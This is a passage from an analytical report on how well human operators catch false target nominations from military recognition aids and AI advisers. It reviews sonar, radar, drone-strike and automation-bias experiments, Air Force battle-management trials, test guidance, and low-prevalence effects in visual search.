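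Crews could object that such a test is unfair because, besides the pixels, they have radio reports, other sensors and hours in which to watch what people do. This is a good reason not to treat the Johnson criteria as an upper limit on the catch rate. Watching the Uruzgan convoy over time revealed its route, which was strong evidence that it was not attacking. The ground commander had asked for helicopters partly because their crews could identify people much better than a jet's crew could from 15,000 feet, and the coloured clothing suggests that he was right.

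But the additional information also helped cause both strikes. In Uruzgan, intercepted radio messages convinced the ground commander that Taliban fighters were surrounding his team, although he could not confirm that any of the speakers were in the three vehicles. In Kabul, analysts watched for eight hours and mostly saw more ordinary behaviour, which they misread. A second source helps catch a false nomination if it is about the object on the screen and would probably show something different if the nomination were false. The convoy's distance from Khod met both conditions, but the radio messages may have met neither.

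The two strikes cannot show how often such information helps, because they were investigated only after civilians had died. Convoys that crews correctly let pass left no comparable public record. A trial could measure the effect by giving some operators only the video and others the video plus realistic radio traffic, maps and intelligence, including reports that are wrong or concern somebody else. It should also reproduce the chain of command. The chief screener and the lawyer in Kandahar both doubted that the convoy was attacking, but the helicopters fired anyway, so testers should count a misidentification as caught only if the engagement is stopped.

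## Experiments with soldiers and image analysts using target recognition aids

Researchers have tested military target recognition aids on people since at least 1980. Most wanted to know whether people find more targets with an aid than without one, so they seldom counted how many of the aid's false nominations people rejected. Only one of the experiments below, from 2025, reports both a catch rate and a wrongful rejection rate.

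### Sonar operators who accepted or rejected each nomination

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 active-duty military personnel with formal training for this work searched sonar scans of the seabed for threats. The researchers inserted simulated threats into scans from practice missions. In three of the four sessions, an aid drew dashed circles around objects that might be the main type of threat, and participants clicked "Accept" or "Reject" for each. A session could last three hours, and participants stayed awake for about 24 hours to complete all four.

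They rejected 73% of the false nominations they looked at when rested, 79% after midnight and 77% the next morning. They also wrongly rejected 22%, 17% and 19% of the correct nominations in the same three sessions. The differences between sessions were too uncertain to show that tiredness changed either rate.

Under the formula introduced earlier, approval by such operators cuts the odds that a nomination is false to between 26% and 34% of what they were before review. The aid's error rates are secret, so nobody outside the project can calculate the system misidentification rate. If 90% of the nominations were correct, the operators would have lowered the rate from 10% to 3 or 4%. If only half were correct, they would have lowered it from 50% to between 20 and 25%.

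These figures are imprecise because each session contained only five threats of the main type, which limited each participant to judging at most five correct nominations, and because wrongful rejection rates varied widely between participants.

The catch rate might also differ for a weapon. In this work, the operators' confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or neutralise a suspected threat, so the navy can check a doubtful acceptance again, and missing a threat can be catastrophic. Someone approving an air strike has more reason to fear a false approval, but may have less time and no tools for measuring the object or adjusting the contrast.

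The paper also reports a "false alarm rate" of 82% for the rested session with the aid. An assessor who subtracted this from 100% would get a catch rate of 18% instead of 73%. The 82% includes errors on objects that the aid did not nominate, and its denominator leaves out most of the seabed objects that participants rightly ignored.

### Why the other experiments yield no comparable catch rate

In most designs, participants could also mark objects that the aid had not nominated, and the researchers pooled these decisions with decisions about the aid's nominations. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested 12 expert radar image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, including targets and distractors. Red rectangles showed a simulated aid's nominations, and the analysts knew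 whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the rectangles were on real targets.

With the 80% aid, the analysts marked 27% of all distractors as targets, compared with 18% on matching images without the aid. The paper does not separate distractors with a rectangle from those without one, so the share of false nominations the analysts caught is uncertain. If they treated both kinds alike, they caught 73%. If one distractor in five had a rectangle and the rectangles caused the whole increase, they caught about a third.

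Other designs gave participants no way to say that there was no target. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an experiment in which 12 volunteers at a US Air Force base looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 radar images, once with and once without a detection algorithm that put four boxes on each image. In a third of the images, all four boxes were on background. Participants found the launcher in 71% of those, so they avoided all four false nominations at least that often. But they were looking for one launcher per image, so at least three of the four boxes had to be wrong, a clue that an operator confirming a nomination doesn't have.

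Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, recruited 70 novices at a Canadian university to search sonar images for mines. Half the images contained one. The simulated aid had two versions, each right on 83% of images. One version nominated something in 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. The other nominated something in 24% of the mine-free images and missed 10% of the mines.

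The paper gives participants' accuracy and average response bias but not their decisions on the aid's false nominations. Under the signal detection formulas, these averages imply that participants reported a mine in about 1% of mine-free images and missed more than a third of the mines. The catch rate would then have been above 90%, largely because participants were reluctant to report a mine. This inference is rough because it treats averages of individual scores as one typical person's scores.

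The US Army came closest to testing a targeting operator's task. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) put 22 trained drone operators through a one-hour mission in a flight simulator. Their main job was to search for a person in a busy civilian area. Meanwhile, an aid flagged possible armoured personnel carriers, and the operators had to confirm or deny each one before the alert disappeared. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half. The researchers recorded the operators' screens and actions but published results only on trust and fatigue.

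Trust scores cannot replace the missing data on decisions. Wilson and colleagues found no difference between the groups on two standard trust questionnaires, although the 90% group agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they would believe the system over themselves. In the seabed experiment, participants trusted the aid less as they grew tired, but the share of false nominations they accepted did not clearly change.

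| Study | Participants | Images | Aid | Time | Result | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 36 trained personnel | Sonar scans | Error rates secret | Up to 3 hours a session | Found 79% of threats with or without the aid, when rested | 73–79% |
| Setter and colleagues | 12 expert analysts | Radar | 80%, 50% or 33% of nominations correct | Self-paced | Share of targets found changed by +13, 0 and −14 points | Not separable |
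| See and colleagues | 12 volunteers | Radar | Launcher boxed in two-thirds of images | Self-paced, about 5.5 seconds | Found 79% of launchers with or without the aid | No reject option |
| Knocton and colleagues | 70 novices | Sonar | Right on 83% of images | Self-paced | 81–82% correct with the aid, 84% in the later session without it | Not reported, perhaps above 90% |
| Wilson and colleagues | 22 drone operators | Simulated drone video | 90% or 70% accurate | One hour, with alerts that expired | No difference on trust questionnaires | Decisions not reported |

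### Aids that identify friends or only mark people

Combat identification aids for soldiers raise a different problem, because many of them do not nominate targets. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes two systems in which a soldier sends a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target. If a signal comes back, the target is a friend. If none does, the target might be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment has failed, as with the Tornado in 2003.

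A false nomination occurs only if the soldier or the display treats silence as a sign of hostility. The closest equivalent of a catch rate would be the share of silent friends whom soldiers decide not to shoot. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a simulated aid of this kind in 2009, and Wilson and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people's reliance on an aid is related to their trust in it. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment on the same decision, in which 12 soldiers had to choose under time pressure whether to engage friendly or threatening targets.

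In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), 28 soldiers searched for and identified simulated people in an immersive virtual environment. The aid marked people without labelling them as friend or enemy, but it could be more likely to detect enemies than friends, or the reverse. A mark on a friend was therefore not a false nomination, although a soldier who shot at that friend would have misidentified them.

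If an aid detects enemies more often than friends, its mark is evidence about a person's identity. For example, if it detects 90% of enemies and 60% of friends, and there are equal numbers of each, 60% of the people it marks are enemies. A soldier who does not know about this bias cannot tell how much weight to give a mark.

### Difficult images and aids that over-call

In the radar experiment, the terrain affected accuracy more than the aid did. Without the aid, participants found the launcher in 95% of images of an open field, 80% of images of a treeline and 63% of images with scattered small pines. When all four boxes were wrong, they found it in every image of the open field, but in only 61% of images of the treeline and 51% of images with pines.

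See and colleagues concluded that an aid whose nominations are all false is worse than no aid, since participants found the launcher in 71% of the images with only false boxes and in 79% without the aid. But the 79% is an average over all 180 images, including those in which the algorithm had boxed the launcher. Images in which an algorithm misses the launcher may also be harder for people, so part of the drop could have occurred without any boxes. The results for the open field make this more plausible. Participants did worse there when the boxes covered all three vehicles in the scene (86%) than when they covered none (100%). Differences between the images would explain this more easily than an effect of the boxes. A fair test would compare the same images with and without the false boxes.

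Two older experiments that See and colleagues review suggest that too many false nominations can cancel an aid's benefit. In 1986, Jauer and colleagues found that people designated radar targets correctly 67% of the time without an aid and 90% of the time with an aid that made one false nomination per image. With three false nominations per image, they were correct 67% of the time, the same as without an aid. In 1980, Fulkerson tested an aid that always marked the real target, along with one, four or eight false ones. People did significantly better with the aid than without it only when it marked one false target.

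The mine experiment compares over-calling and missing more directly, because both versions of the aid were equally accurate overall. Participants were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects with the over-calling version than in their later session without an aid, but not with the version that missed more. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other, however, so this is only weak evidence that over-calling is the worse fault.

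Over-calling also lowers *p*, the share of nominations to the confirming operator that are correct. That share was 87% for the version that missed more mines and 79% for the one that over-called. If the operator's catch rate and wrongful rejection rate were the same with both versions, the over-calling version would produce nearly twice as many false approvals per correct approval.

The effects of time are less clear. In 1991, Kibbe and Weisgerber gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to identify ships in infrared images, and their accuracy did not depend on the time allowed. In a 1997 experiment by Entin and Entin, people took about 25% longer with an aid that offered its closest match and a confidence rating, perhaps because they needed time to call up that information. They were also more accurate than without the aid, so the extra time may have been worthwhile, but an army that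 wants faster identification might not get it from such an aid.

### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

The analysts in Setter and colleagues' study adjusted to what they knew about the aid. With the 80% aid, they found 71% of targets, compared with 58% on matching images without it, and also marked more distractors. With the 50% aid, neither rate changed appreciably. With the 33% aid, they found 52% of targets, compared with 66% without it, and marked fewer distractors.

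The analysts had changed how much evidence they required, and the researchers found no significant effect on sensitivity (d′). With only 12 analysts, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The paper's table is also inconsistent about the direction of the differences in d′, so it is unclear whether the analysts were slightly better or slightly worse with the 33% aid. All of them knew the aid's reliability, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of telling them.

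Knocton and colleagues made that comparison by telling only half their participants how often the aid would over-call. The uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when using the over-calling version, while the informed group's criterion hardly changed. Part of the uninformed group's shift could reflect the greater number of nominations, since a person who trusts each nomination equally will report more mines when the aid nominates more. Informed participants also trusted the aid more, but they were not significantly better at detecting mines.

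The two results are compatible if people respond mainly to *p*. The odds that a nomination was correct ranged from 4:1 to 1:2 for Setter and colleagues' analysts, but only from about 6.5:1 to 3.75:1 for Knocton and colleagues' participants, who therefore had much less reason to change their criterion.

The wording of a disclosure can also mislead operators. The script in the mine experiment gave the rate of false nominations as 12% or 24% of trials, but those percentages applied only to the half of trials without mines. A participant who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false nominations as there were. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future experiments disclose how often a nomination is correct, because operators seem to be particularly sensitive to that figure. Operators also need that figure when deciding whether to confirm a nomination.

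More information about each nomination does not always help. In 1996 Entin, Entin and Serfaty tested aids that nominated silhouettes hidden in visual noise and offered different kinds of supporting information. An aid that listed the three closest matches produced the best performance when it made few false nominations and the worst when it made many.

### The 70% rule of thumb

The experiments on target recognition do not support a fixed reliability threshold below which an aid is worse than no aid, although automation researchers often cite one of about 70%. The experiments also do not all measure reliability in the same way. Setter and colleagues use the share of nominations that are correct. Knocton and colleagues use the share of images on which the aid is right, whether or not it nominates a target. Experiments on identifying ships use how often the aid names the right class.

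An aid with 50% reliability can be helpful or useless, depending on how often guessing would be right. Guessing which of seven classes a ship belongs to would succeed about 14% of the time, so an aid that is right half the time does far better. But if half of all images contain a mine, guessing whether an image contains one would also be right half the time, so the aid adds nothing.

Several aids below the threshold helped or did no clear harm. Among the studies See and colleagues reviewed, Weisgerber and Savage (1990) found that people identified ships more accurately with an aid that was right 50% of the time, and Adams (1991) found the same with one that was right 60% of the time. Kibbe and Weisgerber found no significant benefit at 50%. Entin and colleagues' less accurate aid improved detection, although it flagged 40% of non-targets as well as 90% of targets. About half the objects were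 targets, so roughly 69% of its nominations were correct. Setter and colleagues' analysts found about as many targets with the 50% aid as without it.

The mine-detection aid, however, was well above the threshold at 83%, and participants did slightly worse with its over-calling version than in their later session without the aid. With either version, they were less accurate than the aid itself.

Another 70% figure comes from observers' opinions of aids rather than their performance with them. In 1991 Becker, Hayes and Gorman had observers rate the tactical value of 16 simulated aids. Only two scored above 50 out of 100. One aid found 70% of targets and the other found 90%, and neither made more than one false nomination per image. A designer might use this result to predict whether soldiers will accept an aid, but it does not show that less accurate aids make soldiers perform worse.

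People also make poor use of good aids. The trained personnel in the seabed experiment rejected about one correct nomination in five and found no more threats with the aid than without it. In the radar experiment, the algorithm drew a box around the launcher in two-thirds of the images, but participants' overall accuracy did not improve. Their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale, so an operator who feels surer with an aid is not necessarily more accurate.

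Even a reliable threshold would only help an army decide whether people do better with an aid than searching alone. The system misidentification rate also depends on the operator. If 60% of nominations are correct and the operators perform like those in the seabed experiment, between 15% and 19% of approvals are false, compared with 20% if 80% of nominations are correct and the operator approves them all.

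### Older aids and current classifiers

Most of these experiments predate the neural networks now used to recognise targets. See and colleagues' algorithm detected clusters of pixels that stood out from their surroundings. It also had a classification stage, but there were too few training images to use it. The algorithm proposed up to 51 regions per image, and the experimenters kept the four strongest because earlier studies had found that people would not tolerate more than four false nominations. Operators in the field might get longer lists.

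In their experiments, Setter, Knocton and Wilson chose the aid's error rates themselves. This isolates the effect of reliability well, but it may not reproduce the errors a real classifier makes. If researchers place false nominations without regard to difficulty, many will be easier to dismiss than a real classifier's, and the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

Smith and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and colleagues in which people trusted and relied on an aid less after it made mistakes on easy objects, even though it was perfect on difficult ones. A current classifier that makes few obvious mistakes could therefore gain more trust than the aids in older experiments, and its remaining mistakes would be harder to notice. Both effects would lower the catch rate.

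Smith and colleagues' aid is the best guide to current equipment because they designed it to nominate correct and false objects at rates like those of systems in service in 2025. A navy that knows those rates could use the published catch rate to calculate its system misidentification rate, if the experiment's false nominations were as hard to recognise as the real system's.

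## Who takes part in trials and how real the task is, from West Point to Nellis

Serving operators are hard to recruit for experiments, so researchers often test students or the public on tasks that take minutes and put nobody in danger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young members of the public to test whether military participants respond to AI advice differently from civilians.

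### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The cadets took the survey in May 2025. All were taking a required course on international relations, and 45% of those invited completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians came from a survey that two of the same researchers had run in nine countries in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

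Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some of these features partly or wholly hidden.

In each of these ten rounds, participants gave a first answer and then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. They were shown their first answer again and could keep or change it. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They also described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

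The main results are for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The paper also reports 8.3% and 18.2%, respectively, for what looks like the same behaviour, because it uses two different denominators.

The lower pair appears to count every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. There were 516 such trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, about as many as the design would produce. The higher pair comes from a statistical model that includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. About half of the advice was wrong, so the restriction roughly doubles the rates. The higher pair is more useful here because it excludes trials in which there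 was no wrong advice to follow. The cadets' rate is imprecise because it rests on about 20 switches, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%.

According to the paper, the analysis included only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but that filter should have left far fewer trials than these counts show. The counts probably include trials in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start.

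This also affects the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. If half the advice was correct, that would mean they rejected about 90% of the correct advice, which is unlikely. The 45% probably includes many participants whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change, so it can't be used as a wrongful rejection rate. The overall rates of changing an answer are also inconsistent, at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in the text but 14% and 23% in the tables.

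### From switching to a catch rate

The 8.3% leaves out cadets who had misjudged the aircraft before they saw the AI's advice. When the AI then gave the same wrong answer, they had no reason to switch, and the error went uncorrected. The 8.3% therefore doesn't mean that cadets caught about 92% of the AI's errors.

The paper does not report how accurate the first answers were, but in practice rounds cadets scored 77% and the public scored 52%. If first answers were equally accurate, then of every 100 aircraft the AI got wrong, cadets would have misjudged 23 at first and switched to the wrong answer on another 8. They would have ended with the right answer on about 69, and the public on about 34. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features. The estimates also include cases in which the AI called an enemy aircraft friendly, which would not be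 a nomination.

The public's score of 52% is barely better than chance. Someone guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the gap between the groups may reflect differences in skill at recognising aircraft as much as attitudes to AI. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only crudely.

The cadets were also more often male than the public sample (72% against 43%) and more likely to have studied science or engineering (59% against 36%). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have changed how willing people were to accept a machine's answer. The researchers argue that the three-year gap does not matter because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. American university students tested in 2025 would have made a better comparison.

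Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their model, knowledge and experience of AI had no significant association with following wrong advice. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so cadets who relied on the description were misled. Relying on such descriptions would help them in service only if the claims about testing were true.

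### How a confirming operator's task differs

The most important difference is probably the order of information. A confirming operator sees the nomination first and may never form an independent opinion. The cadets committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to adopt the AI's answer. Cadets who saw the AI's answer first might have accepted more of its errors.

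The AI was also wrong half the time, much more often than a fielded classifier should be. Participants received no feedback after the practice rounds, so they may not have realised how often it was wrong, but anyone who noticed a few obvious errors had reason to be suspicious. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show the effects of fatigue or a long run of correct nominations, and a mistaken answer harmed nobody.

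The main results also exclude the five harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden and nobody could be sure of the answer. Excluding them makes it possible to tell which switches were mistakes, but it removes the rounds most like a poor video link.

Some differences would favour a real operator. A trained air defence crew knows more about aircraft than a cadet who has just learned three features, and it may also have a flight path, a radio and other sensors. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether such a crew would catch more or fewer errors than the cadets did. It suggests that a result from the public can be badly wrong for a military group, even one of similar age and education.

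### The nine-country survey and the simulated drone strikes

In an earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They saw no reason to expect the public to differ from the junior military personnel who would do this work, but the West Point result casts doubt on that assumption.

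The survey's main finding is that people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this peak as automation bias in people who know just enough to be overconfident. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the result measures how much people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it too much.

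The survey gives little support for using such a questionnaire to select an army's operators, since AI background and the other characteristics measured explained only 1 or 2% of the variation in whether people changed their answers. With AI advice, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

In two simulated drone-strike experiments, people deferred to a machine far more often. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 university students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde (~) for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had. After a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random,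 they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58% of their identifications and the online participants 67%. The students were right 72% of the time at first, but only 54% after the robot disagreed. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 68% of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65% when the disagreement came as text from a plain machine.

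| Experiment | Participants | Evidence available | Response to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Aircraft features, for 7 or 10 seconds | Switched to a wrong answer in 8% of trials with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young civilians | The same | Switched to a wrong answer in 18% of such trials |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students | A symbol shown for 0.65 seconds, then removed | Reversed 58% of answers when the robot disagreed |
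| Holbrook and colleagues | 423 online adults | The same | Reversed 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |

The percentages again have different denominators, because the aircraft experiment's trials with wrong advice include some where the participant was already wrong. After a correction for this based on practice scores, cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed, and young civilians about 35%. Both figures are still well below those for the drone strikes.

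The type of evidence could explain much of the remaining gap. Once the symbol had gone, participants in the drone task had to rely on memory, and looking harder at the photograph could not help them. Those who reversed an answer had been less confident in it (49 out of 100 among the students) than those who kept theirs (66). The online participants also rated the robot as more capable than themselves and could not tell from the task that its answers were random. Deferring to it was therefore more reasonable than it appears from the results. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not model how a military identifies targets.

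Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation. In their experiments, participants gave a first answer before hearing the robot's, yet still changed most of the answers that differed from it. If operators cannot go back to the evidence, an independent first judgement may not protect them much.

As in the seabed experiment, people's stated trust in a machine may not match how they respond to it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, even when they agreed with its recommendation.

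### The Air Force's trials with serving personnel

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of experiments in which serving battle managers work with AI tools. The Air Force held three in 2025 with the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a command-and-control laboratory in Las Vegas. The participants were much closer to real operators than students are, but the published results include little information on how well they caught the tools' mistakes.

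In the second experiment, teams chose a weapon for a target that had already been identified. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that human-only teams competed against teams with AI tools. Major General Robert Claude, one of the officers in charge, said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took about 16 minutes to produce three.

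Claude added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For instance, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He concluded that a human would have to check the options for the foreseeable future. Spotting the cloud problem is much the same job as rejecting a false nomination. However, the article does not report how many options were unworkable or how many of those the operators rejected.

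For the third experiment, in which American, Canadian and British operators planned courses of action, the Air Force did publish a measure of quality. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, reports that 97% of the best machine-generated solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options from human planners, who typically took around 19 minutes.

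The comparison sets the best software against typical people, which favours the software. The public accounts also do not appear to include who judged the options, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. If the tools' developers helped to set the standard, for example, their software might have met it more easily. The 97% is a score for the software alone and corresponds roughly to *p*, the share of nominations that are correct. No published figure corresponds to the catch rate.

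Even the simpler measures vary between accounts. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that the machines in the second experiment generated 30 times as many recommendations as people working alone. Claude's figures, ten options against three, give a ratio of only about three. The two officials may have been counting different things, but we can't tell without a published method.

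Frost also predicted that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine working alone. To test this, the Air Force would have to publish results for people alone, software alone and the two together, all judged the same way. The large meta-analysis described earlier found that, on average, combinations did worse than whichever of the person or the machine was better alone.

*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two vendors' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. Checking them all would also be difficult, since one person reviewing them as they arrived would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. The systems ranked their solutions, so an operator could look only at the top few, but the ranking would then determine which errors the operator could catch.

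The Air Force designed DASH partly to develop the tools. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes operators working on the same floor as software developers and giving feedback that shaped the tools during the experiment. This is a sensible way to build software, but it weakens DASH as a test of error-catching, because people who helped to build a tool may know its faults better than later users will, or may be more inclined to trust it.

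The same article reports that researchers collected data on operators' workload in the latest event, which could help explain missed errors if the Air Force also records those errors. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, July 2026) reports that the Air Force saw faster decisions and better human-machine teaming in another battle management experiment. Faster decisions are good evidence of a lower workload or a better tool only if their quality has not fallen.

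### A simulation that changes only the human's role

Even with the same operators and software, results may depend on how the work is divided between them. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) explored this in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* with a computer simulation of a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear, and a human or an AI chooses the route. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies more with the terrain.

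The researchers kept the technical performance the same and changed the human's role. In one version, a human had to approve the AI's classification. In another, the human and the AI each classified the terrain they were better at. Other versions let the human veto the AI's choice of route, or let the AI overrule the human when it was much more confident. They compared travel times, classification errors and the number of mines hit.

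The arrangement of human and AI significantly affected the results, and so did its interaction with the environment. Some arrangements produced results outside the range between a human alone and an AI alone. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same changed how some arrangements compared with others. A catch rate measured under one arrangement may therefore not apply after an army changes who sees what or who makes the final decision.

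However, no real people took part. The simulated approver was programmed to become more willing to trust the AI after each correct AI decision and more suspicious after each mine strike. The results show what could happen if people behaved this way, but not how large the effect would be with real operators. Statistical significance also means little here, because researchers can run the simulation as often as they like.

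The approver's rule also relies on immediate feedback, which a targeting operator rarely gets. Under this rule, an operator who never learned of the errors would only become more trusting.

### What American test guidance asks for

Official guidance already covers several of these problems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises earlier advice from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, including 13 recommendations on how people use AI systems. One is to assess the quality of training on "representative warfighters—not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". A golden crew is one chosen or prepared so well that ordinary crews could not match it.

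The guidebook tells testers to measure trust under different operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance. It defines trust as properly calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches that performance. It also tells testers to find out whether operators know the system's limitations, and to measure workload in abnormal as well as normal conditions. Measuring situational awareness with more than operators' own reports, as it recommends, would address one of the weaknesses in the Army's Patriot tests. But it advises testers not to promise such measurements unless they will have the resources to make them.

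It also calls for testing under realistic mission conditions from early in development, because an AI model may behave very differently in use than in a laboratory. Testing should continue once the system is in the field, partly because people often become less engaged as software takes over their tasks.

None of the guidebook's 13 recommendations is to count how many of the system's errors operators catch. The one on trust comes closest, because operators' reliance on the system cannot match its performance if they approve most of its false nominations. But a test team could satisfy that recommendation with a trust questionnaire and an accuracy score without learning what share of the errors operators catch. The guidebook offers advice to government test teams and sets no pass mark for operators.

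### What a credible trial needs

The operators should come from the units that will use the system and have the training those units normally receive. Choosing them at random would prevent commanders from sending their best crews. If only cadets or civilians are available, testers could give the same task to a small group of serving operators and compare the results. They should also measure how well each group identifies the objects without the machine's advice, which would show whether a difference comes from skill or from reliance on it.

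Participants should see information in the same order as they would in service. If the display shows the software's label first, the trial should too, and operators should be able to return to the image whenever the real system allows it. An army could test whether an independent first judgement is worth the extra time by randomly assigning some operators to judge the object before they see the label.

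Trials should include the busiest periods the unit expects, with nominations arriving faster than operators can judge them. Testers should log how long each decision took and what happened to nominations that nobody reviewed. Operators could catch a much smaller share of misidentifications during an attack than an average from a quiet day would suggest.

The consequences of an error are harder to reproduce. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and most took the task seriously. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they seem to have treated the two errors differently. A military trial can also apply the real rules of engagement and make operators explain their decisions to a commander afterwards. It should hold them to account for missed targets as well as false approvals,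 so that they weigh the two errors as they would in combat.

The share of false nominations should be close to what the unit will meet in the field. The West Point and drone-strike experiments used 50%, which lets testers collect many errors quickly but gives operators far more reason for suspicion than they would have if one nomination in 50 were false. If a realistic share would make the trial too long, testers could give two groups different shares, such as 10% and 50%, and see whether the catch rate changes. Anyone who publishes a catch rate should also report the trial's share of false nominations and its wrongful rejection rate.

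## How attention and trust change when errors are rare and watches long

Most of the trials described so far lasted between a few minutes and a few hours and gave people many errors to catch. In service, errors may be much rarer and shifts much longer. If 1% of nominations are false and an operator reviews 20 a day, more than a third of five-day weeks will contain no false nominations. Psychologists have studied rare targets and long watches since the 1940s, mostly with radar displays, baggage X-rays and medical images. A confirming operator has to detect false nominations, so *prevalence* here means the share of nominations that are false.

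### Why people miss what seldom appears

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed far more of the tools when few pictures contained one. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. The experiment made the problem widely known, and the same group found the effect again in 2007 with simulated baggage X-rays.

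| Task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 7% (a tool in 50% of pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays | 20% (in 50% of bags) | 46% (in 2%) |
| Prohibited items in a phone game | 8% (items with a frequency above 1%) | 73% (30 very rare items) |
| Threats on several surveillance cameras | about 25% (25 threats in two hours) | about 45% (2 threats in two hours) |

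The third row comes from Airport Scanner, a game in which players inspect simulated luggage. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from the game, and Medical Xpress (2013) gives the detection rates. Players missed particular items because those items hardly ever appeared, not because they had got used to empty bags, since half of the bags contained something to find. An operator who often rejects tractors mislabelled as tanks might likewise miss the first ambulance mislabelled as a tank, and an average catch rate would hide this. The surveillance figures are from FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).

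Professionals show the effect too. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that trained screeners miss rare targets. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), 71 working screeners found fewer prohibited items when one bag in eight contained one than when half did.

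*Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) attributes the misses to changes in two separate thresholds. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up searching sooner. Eye-tracking studies support the second effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls.

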